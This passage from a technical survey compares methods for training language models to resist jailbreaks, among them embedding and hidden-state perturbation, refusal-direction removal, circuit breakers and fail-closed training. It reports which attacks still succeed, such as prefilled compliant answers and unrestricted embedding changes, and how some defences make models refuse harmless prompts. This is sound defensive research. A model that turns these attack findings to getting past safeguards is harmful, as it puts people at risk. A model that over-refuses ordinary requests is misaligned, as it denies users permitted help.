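| Mistral-7B | 87.5% | 90% | 100% |
| with CAT | 17.5% | 77.5% | 100% |

Xhonneux and colleagues also ran the same preference training without perturbations. The suffix attack's success rate fell by 2.5 percentage points for Gemma and rose by 2.5 for Phi, a difference of one prompt in each case. Preference training alone therefore gave no measurable protection against this attack, and the gain came from training on worst-case perturbations.

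The training protected only the region around each prompt, and embedding changes of unrestricted size could still break every model. Training also reduced general ability. Gemma's score on MT-Bench, a conversation test scored out of 10, fell from 5.8 to 4.6 under both methods.

A model trained on text attacks with R2D2 answered only 42.5% of the harmless requests. It refused "Tell me a story" but answered the same request when it began with "Could you please". The harmful training prompts were mostly commands, so the model had partly learned to refuse requests phrased as commands.

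*Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (2026) describes a later method, MixAT, which adds some text attacks to embedding perturbations at a similar running time.

### Perturbing the hidden states

Latent adversarial training (LAT) applies the perturbation inside the network. In *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024) perturbed the hidden states of the prompt's tokens at four layers, limiting the length of the change separately at each layer. They searched for changes that made a harmful answer more likely, then trained the model to refuse anyway.

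One experiment on Llama-3-8B compared ordinary refusal training with a method that combines LAT and embedding perturbations. Ordinary training cut the success rate of adversarial suffixes from 19.7% to 3.9%, and the combined method cut it to 0.9%. For requests rewritten by another model, ordinary training raised attack success from 8.9% to 14.3%, while the combined method lowered it to 3.3%. After the combined training, the model still answered 99.8% of harmless requests, but its score on MMLU, a general knowledge test, fell from 63.8% to 61.3%. The combined method also took nine times as many passes as ordinary training. Because it uses both kinds of perturbation, the experiment doesn't show how much LAT's hidden-state perturbations contributed.

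### Removing the refusal direction

The method that takes the least compute doesn't search for a worst case. In *Robust LLM safeguarding via refusal feature adversarial training*, Yu, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2024) found that four kinds of jailbreak all shift hidden states away from the refusal direction, and that restoring the usual projection on that direction made the attacks largely fail. Their method, ReFAT, removes the direction from the hidden states of harmful prompts during training and teaches the model to refuse without it. This removal is the only perturbation they train against, and they recompute the direction every four training steps.

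They argue that this change is close to the worst possible one, because it reduced refusal more than nearly all of 99 random changes of the same size. That comparison is weak evidence, since random changes in a space with thousands of dimensions rarely affect any particular behaviour much.

The table gives their results for Llama-3-8B. The first three columns of figures are attack success rates, and the last gives forward and backward passes per training step.

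| Training | Suffixes | Rewritten requests | Refusal direction removed | XSTest prompts answered | Passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.1% | 29.9% | 53.3% | 97.2% | – |
| Ordinary refusal training | 28.3% | 29.1% | 50.8% | 96.4% | 1 / 1 |
| R2D2 | 22.5% | 19.4% | 43.9% | 90.2% | 2,566 / 6 |
| CAT | 11.8% | 16.1% | 36.5% | 96.6% | 11 / 11 |
| LAT | 9.1% | 20.7% | 45.0% | 98.0% | 11 / 11 |
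| ReFAT | 13.3% | 11.5% | 10.4% | 97.6% | 1.5 / 1 |

Ordinary refusal training again did almost nothing to protect this model from attacks. ReFAT's lead was largest on the test that matches its own training, but it also did best on rewritten requests. MMLU scores barely changed. The attacks that still worked often led the model to answer in another language or in slang, and Yu and colleagues suggest computing the direction from more varied prompts.

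### Circuit breakers

In *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024) change the hidden states that produce harmful text, so that an answer breaks down even if the model has started to comply. They don't train against perturbed inputs. For harmful text, the loss is the cosine between the model's new hidden states and its original ones, or zero if the cosine is negative, so it reaches its minimum when the new states are at right angles to the old. For ordinary conversations and refusals, a second loss penalizes any change in the hidden states.

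This training tries to leave refusals unchanged, so it needn't widen the gap at the first token, and its main effect should come later in the answer. In Llama-3-8B, it cut the success rate of attacks that supply the start of a harmful answer from 84.9% to 3.3%. Averaged over plain requests and nine kinds of attack, the rate of harmful answers fell from 38.1% to 3.8%. In Mistral-7B, that average fell from 76.7% to 9.8%, compared with 31.7% for a version trained with R2D2.

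General ability fell by less than 1%. On ordinary user conversations, refusals rose from 2.2% to 6.2% in Llama and from 2.0% to 3.4% in Mistral. Models trained on one category of harm were less robust on categories unlike it.

### Short attacks in training, longer ones in testing

For attacks that add text, developers can limit the perturbation set by capping the length of the added text. Longer suffixes tend to be stronger, but they take longer to generate during training. Fu, Ding and colleagues (2025) argue in *Short-length Adversarial Training Helps LLMs Defend Long-length Jailbreak Attacks* that the length of the suffixes used in training needs to grow only with the square root of the length the model should resist. To resist suffixes four times as long, developers would double the length of the training suffixes.

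Their theorem concerns a much simpler problem. A transformer with one attention layer and no softmax sees N solved examples of a linear regression problem and predicts the answer to a new one. An attacker adds M further examples and can shift each by a limited distance. If training uses M_train such examples and the test uses M_test, then

squared error ≤ O(d) + O(d²/N) + O(N² · M_test² / M_train⁴)

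where d is the number of dimensions and O(·) hides constant factors. The last term depends on the fourth power of √M_test / M_train, so it stays the same when M_test quadruples and M_train doubles.

The proof assumes that the attacker's examples don't greatly outnumber the clean ones, and that training minimizes an upper bound on the adversarial loss instead of the loss itself. It also shows only how the bound scales, not that the error is small. With N = 100, M_test = 100 and M_train = 10, the expression in the last term is 10,000. It falls to 1 only when M_train reaches 100, the same length as the test-time attack.

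Fu and colleagues then trained five language models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on suffixes of 5 to 50 tokens and attacked them with suffixes of 5 to 120 tokens. When training and testing used the same kind of attack, attack success correlated with √M_test / M_train in every model, with coefficients above 0.7. This supports the general idea but not the square root specifically, because any ratio that rises with test length and falls with training length would probably correlate too.

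For four other kinds of suffix attack, the correlation held in only some models. Training had already cut the success of two of these attacks to nearly zero in most cases, which left little variation to explain. Training on 20-token suffixes reduced attack success by at least 30%, even for 120-token suffixes. Training on 20-token suffixes took 12 to 14 hours per model, compared with 18 to 20 hours for 50-token suffixes.

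Training on longer suffixes didn't give more protection against rewritten requests. On the model Vicuna, rewritten requests succeeded 84% of the time before training, 42% after training on 20-token suffixes and 55% after training on 50-token suffixes. Resistance to suffixes therefore carried over only partly to rewriting. *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (2026) extends this type of analysis to embedding perturbations.

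### Several independent routes to refusal

If refusal depends on one direction, an attack that suppresses that direction can stop the model from refusing, however strong the refusal signal was. In *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models*, Coalson and Hong (2026) train models to refuse through several directions, so that they still refuse if an attack suppresses some of those directions. The term "fail-closed" comes from safety engineering, where it describes a system that denies access when a part breaks.

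Training runs in ten rounds. Each round searches for a direction whose removal stops the current model from refusing, and adds it to a list. The model then learns to refuse 5,000 harmful prompts with every listed direction removed from its hidden states. A hidden state h becomes h − QQᵀh, where the columns of Q are perpendicular unit vectors that span the listed directions. For example, if the listed directions span the first two axes, (3, 4, 5) becomes (0, 0, 5). On harmless prompts, nothing is removed, and a penalty keeps the model's probabilities close to their original values.

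Removing one direction then matters less. Suppose a model refuses whenever at least one of four signals exceeds 3, and a harmful prompt raises each signal to 5. An attacker has to bring all four down to 3 or below. This only holds if each signal can trigger refusal separately. If the model added them up instead, the total would be a projection onto a single combined direction, and removing that direction would reduce the total to zero.

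In Llama-3-8B, removing all ten learned directions raised harmful answers only from 0% to 1%. When a variant of the training removed only the newest direction in each round, removing all ten afterwards raised harmful answers to 97%. Jailbreaks weakened the first five directions by 10% to 58% but never eliminated all of them. The last five were hardly active on any prompt, so the model may rely on fewer than ten directions to refuse.

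The redundancy is also incomplete. Coalson and Hong used optimization to find a new direction in the finished Llama model, and removing it produced harmful answers to 17.0% of requests. The rate was 93.0% for the original model and 1% for the ten directions the finished model had been trained without.

### Holding refusal scores in place

A wide gap is of little use if later fine-tuning closes it. *Few Tokens, Big Leverage* (2026) reports that the logits of refusal tokens collapse quickly during ordinary fine-tuning. Bach and Tran (2026), in *Guardrails in Logit Space*, try to prevent this with safety token regularization, which adds a penalty to the fine-tuning loss:

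λ · average over positions of Σ (original logit − new logit)²

The sum covers a few tokens typical of refusals, such as "I" and "cannot", and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty preserves the original model's refusals but isn't designed to widen the margin.

Fine-tuning Llama-2-7B on harmless instructions raised its rate of harmful responses from 0% to 23.7% or 31.7%, depending on how many weights the training could adjust. With the penalty on "I", the rates were 2.9% and 0.0%, respectively. Fine-tuning Llama-3-8B on 100 very harmful examples raised its rate from 12.7% to 47.3%, but with penalties on both "I" and "cannot", the rate was 4.0%. The penalties made each training step take about a third longer, and the model learned its new task almost as well as without them.

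The penalty doesn't directly protect the gap. If "cannot" stays at 20 while "Sure" rises from 8 to 25, the gap falls from +12 to −5 and the penalty is still zero. Bach and Tran also found that holding randomly chosen tokens in place made the model safer, so the method may work mainly by limiting how far the hidden states can drift, whichever tokens it uses.

### Retests by attackers who adapt

Defences often lose strength when attackers adapt to them. Schwinn (2024) reached a 100% success rate against circuit breakers by allowing unrestricted changes to the embeddings, whereas Zou and colleagues had measured rates of 9.6% and 15.7% (*Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*). Such changes don't correspond to any text, so circuit breakers could still protect against ordinary jailbreaks.

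Coalson and Hong ran the broadest retest of adversarial training. They applied six kinds of jailbreak to five models, and ran three of them directly against each defended version. The table averages their results over the models. DeepRefusal is a newer method related to ReFAT. Ordinary training here includes answers that start harmfully and then recover.

| Training | Attack success | XSTest prompts answered | MT-Bench |
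|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.4% | 92.4% | 6.6 |
| Ordinary refusal training | 11.1% | 58.8% | 4.9 |
| CAT | 4.5% | 46.4% | 5.6 |
| DeepRefusal | 3.3% | 59.6% | 5.8 |
| LAT | 2.1% | 61.2% | 5.9 |
| Fail-closed | 1.6% | 79.6% | 6.3 |

Models trained with CAT and LAT still resisted most attacks, but they refused far more harmless prompts than earlier tests had found. In Coalson and Hong's test, Llama-3-8B trained with CAT answered 18% of the XSTest prompts, compared with 96.6% in Yu and colleagues' test. Coalson and Hong counted refusal phrases, whereas Yu and colleagues used judge models built to assess whether a reply is safe. If the lower figure is right, part of CAT's resistance comes from refusing almost anything that sounds alarming, which is a change in criterion.

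Fail-closed training had the lowest attack success, but its lead over LAT wasn't statistically significant (p = 0.051). It had a clearer advantage in preserving the models' willingness to answer. Nobody outside the team appears to have retested it. The attacks were run on the defended models but weren't designed to defeat this defence. Coalson and Hong left out ReFAT because it has no official code and they couldn't reliably reproduce its results.

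They also tried attacks outside the main comparison. One attack tried up to 7,200 randomly altered copies of each request. It succeeded on 14% of requests to the fail-closed Llama-2-7B and 12% of those to the fail-closed Gemma-2-2B, down from 98% and 82% for the original models. The six main jailbreaks succeeded against the fail-closed Llama-3-8B only 0.5% of the time on average. But when the attacker supplied the first 5 to 25 tokens of a compliant answer, that model continued with harmful content 83.5% to 87.5% of the time.
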